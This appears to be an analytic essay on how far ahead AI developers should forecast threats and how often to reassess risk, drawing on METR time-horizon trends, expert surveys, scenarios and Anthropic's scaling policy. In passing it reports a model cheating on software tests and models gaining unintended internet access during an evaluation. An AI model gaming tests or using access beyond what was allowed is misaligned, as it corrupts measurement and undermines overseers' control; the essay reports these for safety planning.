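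These thresholds, known as critical intelligence parameters, mark the point at which an enemy capability would stop the weapon from working as intended. One might specify the thickness of an enemy tank's armour. The Department of Defense effectively follows the starting rule. It instructs the armed services to compare the programme's schedule with the date when an adversary may cross a threshold, and to plan and pay for upgrades before that happens.

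An AI developer could set its own thresholds, such as the release of the first freely available model that can get past the developer's filters without human help. It would watch for that event and estimate when it will happen. If deciding on and building new filters takes four months, the developer has to start when it estimates the event is four months away, regardless of when the next full assessment is due.

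Copying the ten-year period would be a mistake. It would extend the assessment in the running example to October 2037, six years after the developer has deleted the weights. It is too short for a ship or an aircraft that serves for 30 years. The Space Force has a better rule, which is to assess the threat at the projected date of initial operational capability and through the anticipated lifecycle. The military rules are also poor evidence that anyone can forecast a decade ahead. They require analysts to look that far because the equipment will still be in use then, whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

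### Open weights and long-lived equipment

If the developer in the example published the weights in October 2027, $R$ would still be nine months, but the rest of the sum would have no upper limit. One way to get a finite number is to count only the model's marginal risk.

Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, a wider gap than Epoch AI's more recent average of four months. If others publish equally dangerous models 12 months after the example's release, then with nine months of preparation the coverage period lasts 9 + 12 + 9 = 30 months and ends in July 2029. This is shorter than the period for the same model behind a paid service.

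That result is suspicious because the gap is an average over general ability, while the developer needs to know about particular dangerous abilities, some of which rivals may decide not to release. Sometimes the gap is small. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. But the argument is also circular. If every developer assumes that someone else will soon publish something equally dangerous, each can excuse its own release by pointing to the next one, and the total danger keeps rising. The 30-month figure may help a developer compare two possible release dates, but the developer can't use it to show that the release is safe.

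For the decision to publish, the starting rule is more useful than the sum. The developer has to finish anything it wants to build into a published model, or test before release, by October 2027, even if the threat won't arrive until 2035. Users can still retrain the model to undo its safety training, and any later safeguard has to come from someone other than the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers instead, the developer can wait until the threat is four months away to start on a filter that takes four months to decide on and build.

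Long-lived equipment usually has an end date, but a distant one. Suppose a manufacturer builds the example's model into hospital scanners, which run it on their own chips. The first scanners go on sale in April 2028, 15 months after the decision to train. The factory makes them for five years, and each scanner lasts 15 years. The last one leaves service 15 + 60 + 180 = 255 months after the decision, in April 2048. If the manufacturer counted only one scanner's life from the first sale, the assessment would end in April 2043 and miss the last five years of use. If it used the military's minimum of ten years after entry into service, the assessment would end in April 2038, when even the oldest scanners have five years left.

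A 21-year threat forecast for an AI model would be nearly useless, but the manufacturer doesn't need one if it can replace the model remotely. If it releases a new model every two years, each forecast only has to cover the time until the next replacement, plus the time the slowest hospital takes to install it. The manufacturer then needs to forecast the full 255 months (about 21 years) only for parts that nobody can change after the sale.

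Those parts deserve more attention than the model does. One may be the digital signature check that a scanner uses to confirm that an update is genuine. Many such checks use cryptography that a large quantum computer would break. If the aggressive forecasts are right and such a machine exists around 2030, its owner could forge updates and install a different model in any scanner whose check the manufacturer can't replace. The oldest scanners would be about two years old, and the last would remain in use for another 18 years. Here $x$ drops out of Mosca's inequality because a forger gains nothing from recording old updates. The manufacturer still has to get the new check into the design before production starts.

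### Errors from the wrong starting date

A forecast of the right length can still miss the end of the coverage period if it starts too early. Suppose the managers in the running example know that the model will be in service for two years, so they ask the security team for a two-year forecast. If those two years start before the model enters service, the forecast will end before the service does.

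| Start of the 24 months | Forecast ends | Months of service left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Latest data used, October 2026 | October 2028 | 12 |
| Decision to train, January 2027 | January 2029 | 9 |
| First internal use, July 2027 | July 2029 | 3 |
| Release, October 2027 | October 2029 | 0 |

All four documents could be titled "two-year threat forecast". The security team would most naturally start from its latest data, but that forecast would leave half of the service life uncovered. Only a forecast that starts at the release date gives the managers what they thought they had asked for, and even that one ends before the developer deletes the weights and before slow attackers finish preparing.

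The error is bigger if the team describes the threat only as it stands on the day of writing. According to Bengio and colleagues' figures, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete roughly tripled in a year. If attackers' tools improved at that rate, an assessment from January 2027 would understate them by a factor of $3^{9/12} \approx 2.3$ at release and $3^{33/12} \approx 20$ at the end of service. The rate may well change, and task length is only a rough measure of danger, but even at half that growth rate, the assessment would understate the tools by a factor of about 4.5 at the end of service.

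People make the same mistake with safeguards. A manager who hears in January 2027 that an isolated data centre takes "18 months" to build may expect it in July 2028. If the decision to build it takes three months, it will be ready in October 2028, 15 months after the weights it is supposed to protect.

The U.S. Army used to require each threat report to show on its cover the date after which nobody could use it for procurement without consulting the intelligence centre that produced it. An AI developer could put a similar date on the cover of its forecast, along with the forecast's starting date and the last date it covers, so that a manager reading it in 2028 doesn't have to work out what "two years" meant.

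## Choosing forecasting methods for months, years and decades

The developer in the running example has to look nine months ahead to the release, 33 months to the end of service and 57 months to the deletion of the weights. No single forecasting method works at all three distances. For the months before release, the developer can measure what AI systems do now and extend the recent trend. For the next few years, it should also ask experts and practised forecasters for probabilities, because people can allow for events that would break a trend. Further out, the developer should put little trust in even good forecasters' probabilities and is better off testing its plans against several different futures.

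### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend in AI capability is the growth of METR's task time horizon. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, from spotting which of four files is a script (three seconds for a person) to speeding up a stock-trading program (eight hours). They collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours, and tested 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025 on the tasks. The 50% task time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the models' horizons gives a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

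Extrapolating from 110-minute tasks to month-long tasks takes 6.5 doublings, because a working month is 167 hours, about 91 times as long. At 207 days per doubling, that is 3.7 years, so a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would appear in December 2028. This is within Kwa and colleagues' range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measurements using a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the more recent trend became steeper. The table repeats the calculation from o3 with several of METR's doubling times.

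| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Month-long tasks arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | December 2028 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | August 2027 |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | November 2026 |

All four rows use the same method and starting model, yet the dates are two years apart. The difference comes partly from the choice of years and partly from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the trend line steeper.

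The last date in the table has passed, and METR's tests can't show directly whether the forecast was right. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate varied widely depending on how cheating was counted, METR also tried discarding the attempts in which the model cheated, which gave 71 hours with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate indirectly that the best available models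 were at 30 to 40 hours. If that is about right, the 89-day trend has already overshot by a factor of four or more.

A forecaster can trust the slope of METR's trend line more than the task lengths it gives. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis kept METR's tasks, however, and METR's own revision shows that using different tasks can change the slope too.

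Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models moved through the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may come from using task length as the scale, which is a reason to be wary of the steepest trend lines.

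### What the trend means for a particular threat

A hacker who can try a thousand targets can use a tool that succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker with only one chance needs a more reliable one. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Closing a fivefold gap takes 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the original rate, so the forecast date for a threat depends heavily on how reliable the attacker's tool has to be.

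Real work is also messier than a test, and agents' time horizons on it appear to be shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents' success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate implies a 50% time horizon of very roughly two to three hours, far below Todd's 30 to 40. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* made a similar comparison at 80% success and found time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of two and a half years if task length doubles every six months. The delay would be longer if, as Naam also argues, real-world task lengths are growing more slowly than the benchmark trend.

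However, a threat forecaster shouldn't apply Naam's discount to every threat. Breaking into software resembles the benchmark more than most office work does, because the attacker can see at once whether an exploit works. Someone planning a biological attack doesn't get such quick feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much. The developer in the example could reasonably use METR's trend for cyberattacks, but would need separate evidence for weapons development.

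Extrapolation can mislead even at short range. METR's six-month projection gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, but METR put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, at 16 hours or more. METR's conclusion about OpenAI may still have been sound, because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and measurements are unreliable at that length. But anyone who treated the worst case as a ceiling for the whole industry would have been wrong within six months.

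### How an error in the growth rate adds up

Suppose a forecaster expects capability to double every $b$ months and it actually doubles every $a$ months. After $t$ months the forecast is too low by a factor of

$$E(t) = \frac{2^{t/a}}{2^{t/b}} = 2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right)}$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 6$ the exponent is $t/12$, so the error itself doubles every year.

| Months ahead | Growth if doubling takes 6 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Error |
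|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 12 | 4-fold | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 24 | 16-fold | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| 33 | 45-fold | 304-fold | 6.7-fold |

After six months, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.4, which the developer would hardly notice because nobody can measure task length that precisely. By the end of service, at month 33, the forecast is too low by a factor of nearly seven.

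By contrast, an error in today's measurement stays the same size, so the 2.3-fold error from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is still 2.3-fold three years later. At these growth rates, the error from using the wrong doubling time exceeds this after about 14 months. The developer therefore gains more from better tests of current models when forecasting for a release nine months away, and more from a better estimate of the growth rate when forecasting for the end of service.

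Converting the error into months helps show whether a safeguard would be ready in time. Suppose an attack becomes practical once attackers' tools can handle tasks eight times as long as they can today. That is three doublings, so the attack becomes practical in 18 months on the slower trend and in 12 on the faster one. A safeguard that takes 15 months to decide on and build would be ready three months early on the slower trend and three months late on the faster one.

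### When the trend changes

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that whatever caused past growth will continue at the same pace. That assumption seems to have failed at Anthropic during 2026. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and reported on 5 November that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A forecaster who extended the old trend by 12 months in October 2025 would have missed about half of the company's progress.

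People who followed the field closely also missed it. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Public data would not have helped much, because the change becomes clear only when the chart includes models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders who extrapolate from public models are using old data, even on the day the latest model comes out.

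There are reasons to doubt the size of the change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses this weakness. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If spending is the main cause, the pace could fall again when funding runs short.

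Forecasts of a change in trend have also been wrong in the other direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that models would reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but progress that year was only somewhat faster than before. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, made up a large share of computing costs, and this may still happen.

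Past data can't show how long exponential growth will last. METR found that steady exponential growth fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first, and METR notes that small differences in the early data can change the predicted ceiling enormously. The developer can only extrapolate at several growth rates and keep reviewing what might change them, such as a chip shortage or AI taking over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

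### Asking forecasters about the next few years

The main reason to ask people is that they can weigh such causes. A useful question has a date and a test that anyone can apply later. The developer in the example might ask, "By July 2029, will someone publish a model that gets past our filters in more than half of its attempts?" Each forecaster should answer and give reasons before seeing the others' answers. The developer can then take the median, but it should also keep a record of the spread.

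The spread in expert forecasts is often large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and about half to disagreement between experts. A developer that consults a single expert will miss the disagreement.

So far, panels have tended to underestimate AI over periods of months to a few years. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Forecasts are often scored by squaring the gap between the stated probability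 and the outcome, so that zero is perfect. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. This was only one of 172 questions, and the institute singled it out as a surprise, so it doesn't show that the forecasters were bad in general.

AI progress has also outpaced shorter forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey run from 20 April to 11 May, asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar error by one specialist, whose median forecast for the 50% task time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours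 early in the year.

The same survey shows how people's forecasts for different dates can be inconsistent. The median expert expected 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, which would take about five months at METR's rate since 2023, but the experts allowed at least three years. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered each question separately. A developer should ask its forecasters about several dates at once and work out the growth rates their answers imply.

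Few long-range forecasts of AI have been scored. In 2025, the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. That forecast wouldn't be wrong if the event came in the 2020s, but a developer who had put off preparing until the late 2030s would be many years late.

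### Checking forecasts of dangerous capabilities

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the same institute, is one of the few publications to give dated forecasts of a dangerous capability with a clear test attached. Most of the experts in it expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. Testers then found that o3, released in April 2025, already had. The experts were forecasting within their own field, and their date was at least five years too late.

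Vague forecasts are harder to judge. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. Amodei's warning looks about right if judged by the lower threshold but premature if judged by the higher one. A company may also treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, so doing so doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Forecasts that companies publish about their own future models are similarly hard to judge unless they name a test.

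The best evidence on very long-range forecasts comes from politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the subjects where expertise hadn't helped at shorter range.

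This is mildly encouraging for slow-moving parts of a threat forecast, such as which states will have skilled hackers in 2035, but less so for AI capability, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change. In Tetlock's earlier work on political experts, accuracy declined towards chance at about five years. Nobody has measured the limit for AI forecasts, but after the missed forecasts of 2025 and 2026 it would be rash to assume it is more than five years.

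### How far long-range views diverge

In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined this as a commercial system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065.

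People often quote the 2050 median without saying that it assumes AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 given that assumption, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Even so, the same assumption gives a 25% chance of AGI before 2040, and a developer concerned about early danger should pay more attention to that chance than to the median.

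People inside AI companies expect much faster progress. Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Mother Jones quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

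These answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because the questions differ. Anthropic's question required a single achievement, whereas the institute's required superiority in every mainly non-physical occupation, a limit on costs and the agreement of a panel. A system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at most of their work, so someone could consistently answer "by 2030" to Anthropic and "2050" to the institute.

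Where Anthropic's staff and the outside panel disagree, it isn't obvious whom to believe. The staff can see models that outsiders can't, but they have also chosen to work at Anthropic, and their impressions can go beyond the evidence. In informal polls, some estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. The outside panel has less at stake, but events have moved faster than it forecast twice in two years. Its members are also changing their minds. Over nine months, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, on a par with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

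### Using scenarios when probabilities are weak

When informed people disagree this much, averaging their dates produces a date that few of them believe. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, instead developed four scenarios for AI up to 2030, which Bengio and colleagues used in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI progress stalls in one, slows in another, continues at its recent pace in the third and accelerates in the fourth. The OECD considers all four plausible. A planner can work out what would go wrong with a plan in each scenario without deciding which is most likely.

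The running example can use the same four paths with invented growth rates. As before, the dangerous attack needs tools that can handle tasks eight times as long as those the January 2027 tools can handle.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Attack becomes practical | Stage of the model's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | none | not at all | none |
| Slows | 12 months | January 2030 | service over, weights still stored |
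| Continues | 6 months | July 2028 | nine months after release |
| Accelerates | 4 months | January 2028 | three months after release |

Comparing the scenarios shows the developer when each defence is useful, which a single average date would have hidden. In the slow scenario, better filters on the service are useless against this attack because the service has already ended, but protection for the stored weights still matters. If progress continues or accelerates, the developer needs both. Weight protection is therefore useful in three of the four scenarios and better filters in two, which is a reason to fund weight protection first if the two cost about the same. Treating these counts as probabilities would mean guessing that each scenario has a one-in-four chance, and the method was meant to avoid that guess.

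Scenarios are only useful if they differ in ways that affect the decision. The OECD's four scenarios differ in the speed of AI progress, so the developer should add some that vary something else, such as whether a rival publishes an equally capable model or a thief obtains the weights in the first month. It should also write down early signs of each scenario. For example, if METR found on its next visit to a company that the pace had doubled again, the developer would stop planning around the slow scenario.

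### Acting on forecasts that are probably wrong

A sceptic can fairly object that forecasts of AI beyond a year or two are too poor to act on. Experts' forecasts about AI in virology were off by five years. Extrapolations of METR's trend differ by two years depending on which tasks and years the forecaster picks. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real-world task lengths more than 100-fold. A company that spends money now on a threat forecast for 2030 may prepare for the wrong threat, and it will have less to spend on the attacks it already faces.

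A developer that declines to forecast and puts off building its isolated data centre is still, in effect, betting that it won't need the building for at least the next 21 months. Policymakers face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early risks locking in measures that turn out not to work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

A poor forecast can still be good enough for a particular choice. Suppose the data centre costs an extra $200 million and would almost certainly prevent a theft that would do $4 billion of harm. It is worth building if the chance of such a theft is above 5%. If the developer's forecasters give estimates ranging from 10% to 60%, every estimate supports building it. If the extra cost were $1 billion, the threshold would be 25%, which is within the forecasters' range, and the developer would have good reason to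 pay only for the design and the site while it looked for better evidence.

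## Deciding how often to reassess and how much margin to keep

A developer that can trust its forecasts for only about a year can cover the 33 months to the end of service with a series of short forecasts, acting on each one and replacing it before it becomes unreliable. But the safety margin must then be wide enough that models can't reach the dangerous level before the developer has reassessed them and built a safeguard.

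### Calculating the margin

Call the point at which the developer starts building the warning level. In the worst case, a model passes it the day after an assessment. The developer finds out at the next assessment and only then starts on the safeguard. If effective compute grows by a factor of $G$ a year, assessments are $I$ months apart, and a safeguard takes $L$ months including the time to decide on it, the margin must cover growth of

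$$M = G^{(I+L)/12}$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, assessments are six months apart and the safeguard takes three months to put in place, the exponent is 9/12 and the margin is about 5.6. The developer can leave its safeguards as they are only if a model with 5.6 times the effective compute of the current one would still fall short of the dangerous level.

| Months between assessments | Margin at tenfold growth a year | Margin at hundredfold growth a year |
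|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 12 | 18 | 316 |

If the rate of progress doubles, tenfold annual growth becomes hundredfold, because two years of progress fit into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a similar example, in which ninefold growth becomes 81-fold. At hundredfold growth, a 5.6-fold margin expected to last nine months runs out in four and a half. Since the safeguard takes three of those months, the developer would have had to reassess after six weeks.

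Assessing more often can't remove the need for a margin, because the safeguard still takes three months to build. Even a developer that tested its models every day would need a 1.8-fold margin at tenfold growth.

Rushed tests are also less accurate, and measurement error multiplies the margin. If the tests might understate a model by the equivalent of a twofold difference in effective compute, the margin rises from 5.6 to 11. Moving from six-monthly to three-monthly assessments cuts the growth part of the margin by a factor of 1.8, but the total margin still increases if hurrying makes the possible error more than 1.8 times larger. At hundredfold annual growth, that threshold is 3.2. Faster progress is therefore a reason to test more often, even if the tests are rougher.

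It is hard to find out what a model with 5.6 times the effective compute could do, so a developer can instead express the margin in something testers measure directly, such as task length. Suppose an attack becomes practical once models can handle tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. If task length doubles every 131 days, it grows 4.3-fold in nine months, so the developer should start on the safeguard when its models reach 39 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the warning level is 20 hours. METR already considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer at the frontier would need longer test tasks before it could use this method. Todd's indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models suggests that they are already around or past both warning levels.

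### What each kind of trigger misses

Dates, amounts of compute and events each have gaps as triggers for reassessment. Suppose the model in the running example will have ten times its predecessor's effective compute by the end of its six-month training run, and that its effective compute rises steadily throughout. The model would match its predecessor after about 18 days and reach four times that level in mid-March 2027.

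| Trigger | When it applies to the example's model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months from the decision | January and July of each year | the rise during training; changes just before release |
| Every fourfold increase in effective compute | mid-March 2027 only | better tools and attacks during 27 months of use |
| First internal use and release | July and October 2027 | a dangerous half-trained model; anything after release |

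The formula also assumes smooth growth, which doesn't hold in this example. The training run compresses a year's growth into six months, so a 5.6-fold margin measured on the predecessor in January would be used up by mid-April. Before a large run, the developer should set its margin by the run's planned size, or schedule a test partway through.

Reassessing only on fixed dates can also miss whole models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A developer that produced models at that rate and tested only every six months could train one, use it for research and replace it without assessing it.

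A trigger based on raw training compute would have given no special warning of Anthropic's acceleration, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the trigger is based on effective compute, the developer has to measure how much its algorithms have improved to know whether it has reached it.

An event can trigger a reassessment only if someone notices it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic revised an old risk assessment only after it noticed the gap. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes another case, in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review after the incidents at OpenAI.

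The usual remedy is to reassess at whichever trigger comes first. In the example, the developer would assess the risks in January, March, July and October 2027, then every six months until service ends. After that, it still has to reassess the risk of theft until it deletes the weights.

### Anthropic's intervals from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has tried most of these approaches. The first version, published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to risk tiers.

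| Version | When to assess | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | every fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | sixfold effective compute |
| October 2024 | every fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements after training | a case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| February 2026, since revised | Risk Report every three to six months, plus reports on individual models | no fixed number |

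Anthropic lengthened the interval in 2024 because a three-month cycle had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls from the first year on its policy page. One round of evaluations finished three days late because the teams used the extra time to get better performance out of the model. Some evaluations lacked basic prompting techniques. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence.

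On the assumptions used above, a sixfold buffer would have been ample for assessments every three months, which need a 3.2-fold buffer, and only just enough for assessments every six months, which need 5.6-fold. Anthropic doubled the interval and dropped the sixfold figure in the same revision. Its reason for dropping the figure was honest, since a buffer offers no protection if nobody can measure it. But a margin was still needed, and "sufficiently far" from a threshold is much harder for an outsider to check than "sixfold".

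The third version, published on 24 February 2026, changed the interval and introduced Risk Reports, which assess Anthropic's models together and explain why the company thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic stopped presenting some of the most demanding safeguards as its own commitments and now recommends them for the whole industry. It no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low.

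Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the results can no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Reassessing every six months doesn't help if the only informative test takes longer than that. The company's other main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

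*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports another argument for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any reassessment that can stop a product has this problem. Still, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. On balance, though, they prefer a policy that the company will actually follow.

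Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic has revised it four times since February, and changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. The company presents the changes as clarifications of a threshold that has proved difficult to define, but a developer can't keep a steady margin below a threshold whose definition changes twice in four months.

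### How the Risk Reports have worked

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, nearly six months after the first. The report described the company's models as of 15 July. Its policy now allows up to 30 days between this coverage date and publication, so that reports can be thorough without having to include last-minute changes. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

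The margin should include the reporting delay. If the next report appears six months after the last, a risk that arose on 16 July 2026 could go unreported until mid-February 2027, seven months later. Assuming tenfold annual growth and a further three months to put safeguards in place, counting seven months instead of six raises the margin from a factor of 5.6 to 6.8.

Anthropic's policy reduces this exposure by requiring the company to publish an analysis in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The second is within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The second rule matters for models like "Model 2", which the August report covered. Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no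 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so a rule tied only to public releases would not have applied. However, the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that.

Anthropic has since added its own delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. In the running example, this would move the model's first use in research from the start of July to the middle of the month and give the assessors two weeks with the finished model.

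Outside reviewers have found problems that following the schedule alone would not reveal. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the first report's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence about the model had appeared since the model's release. It also recommended more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before capabilities do.

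### A threshold with no room for error

The dispute over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed the need for leading indicators. One way to meet the policy's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The August report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR had access to the private version, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

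METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, read METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

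The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The upper end is almost one and a half times the central estimate. With errors of that size, a developer that wanted to act before the true figure reached 2 would have to act when its central estimate reached about 1.4.

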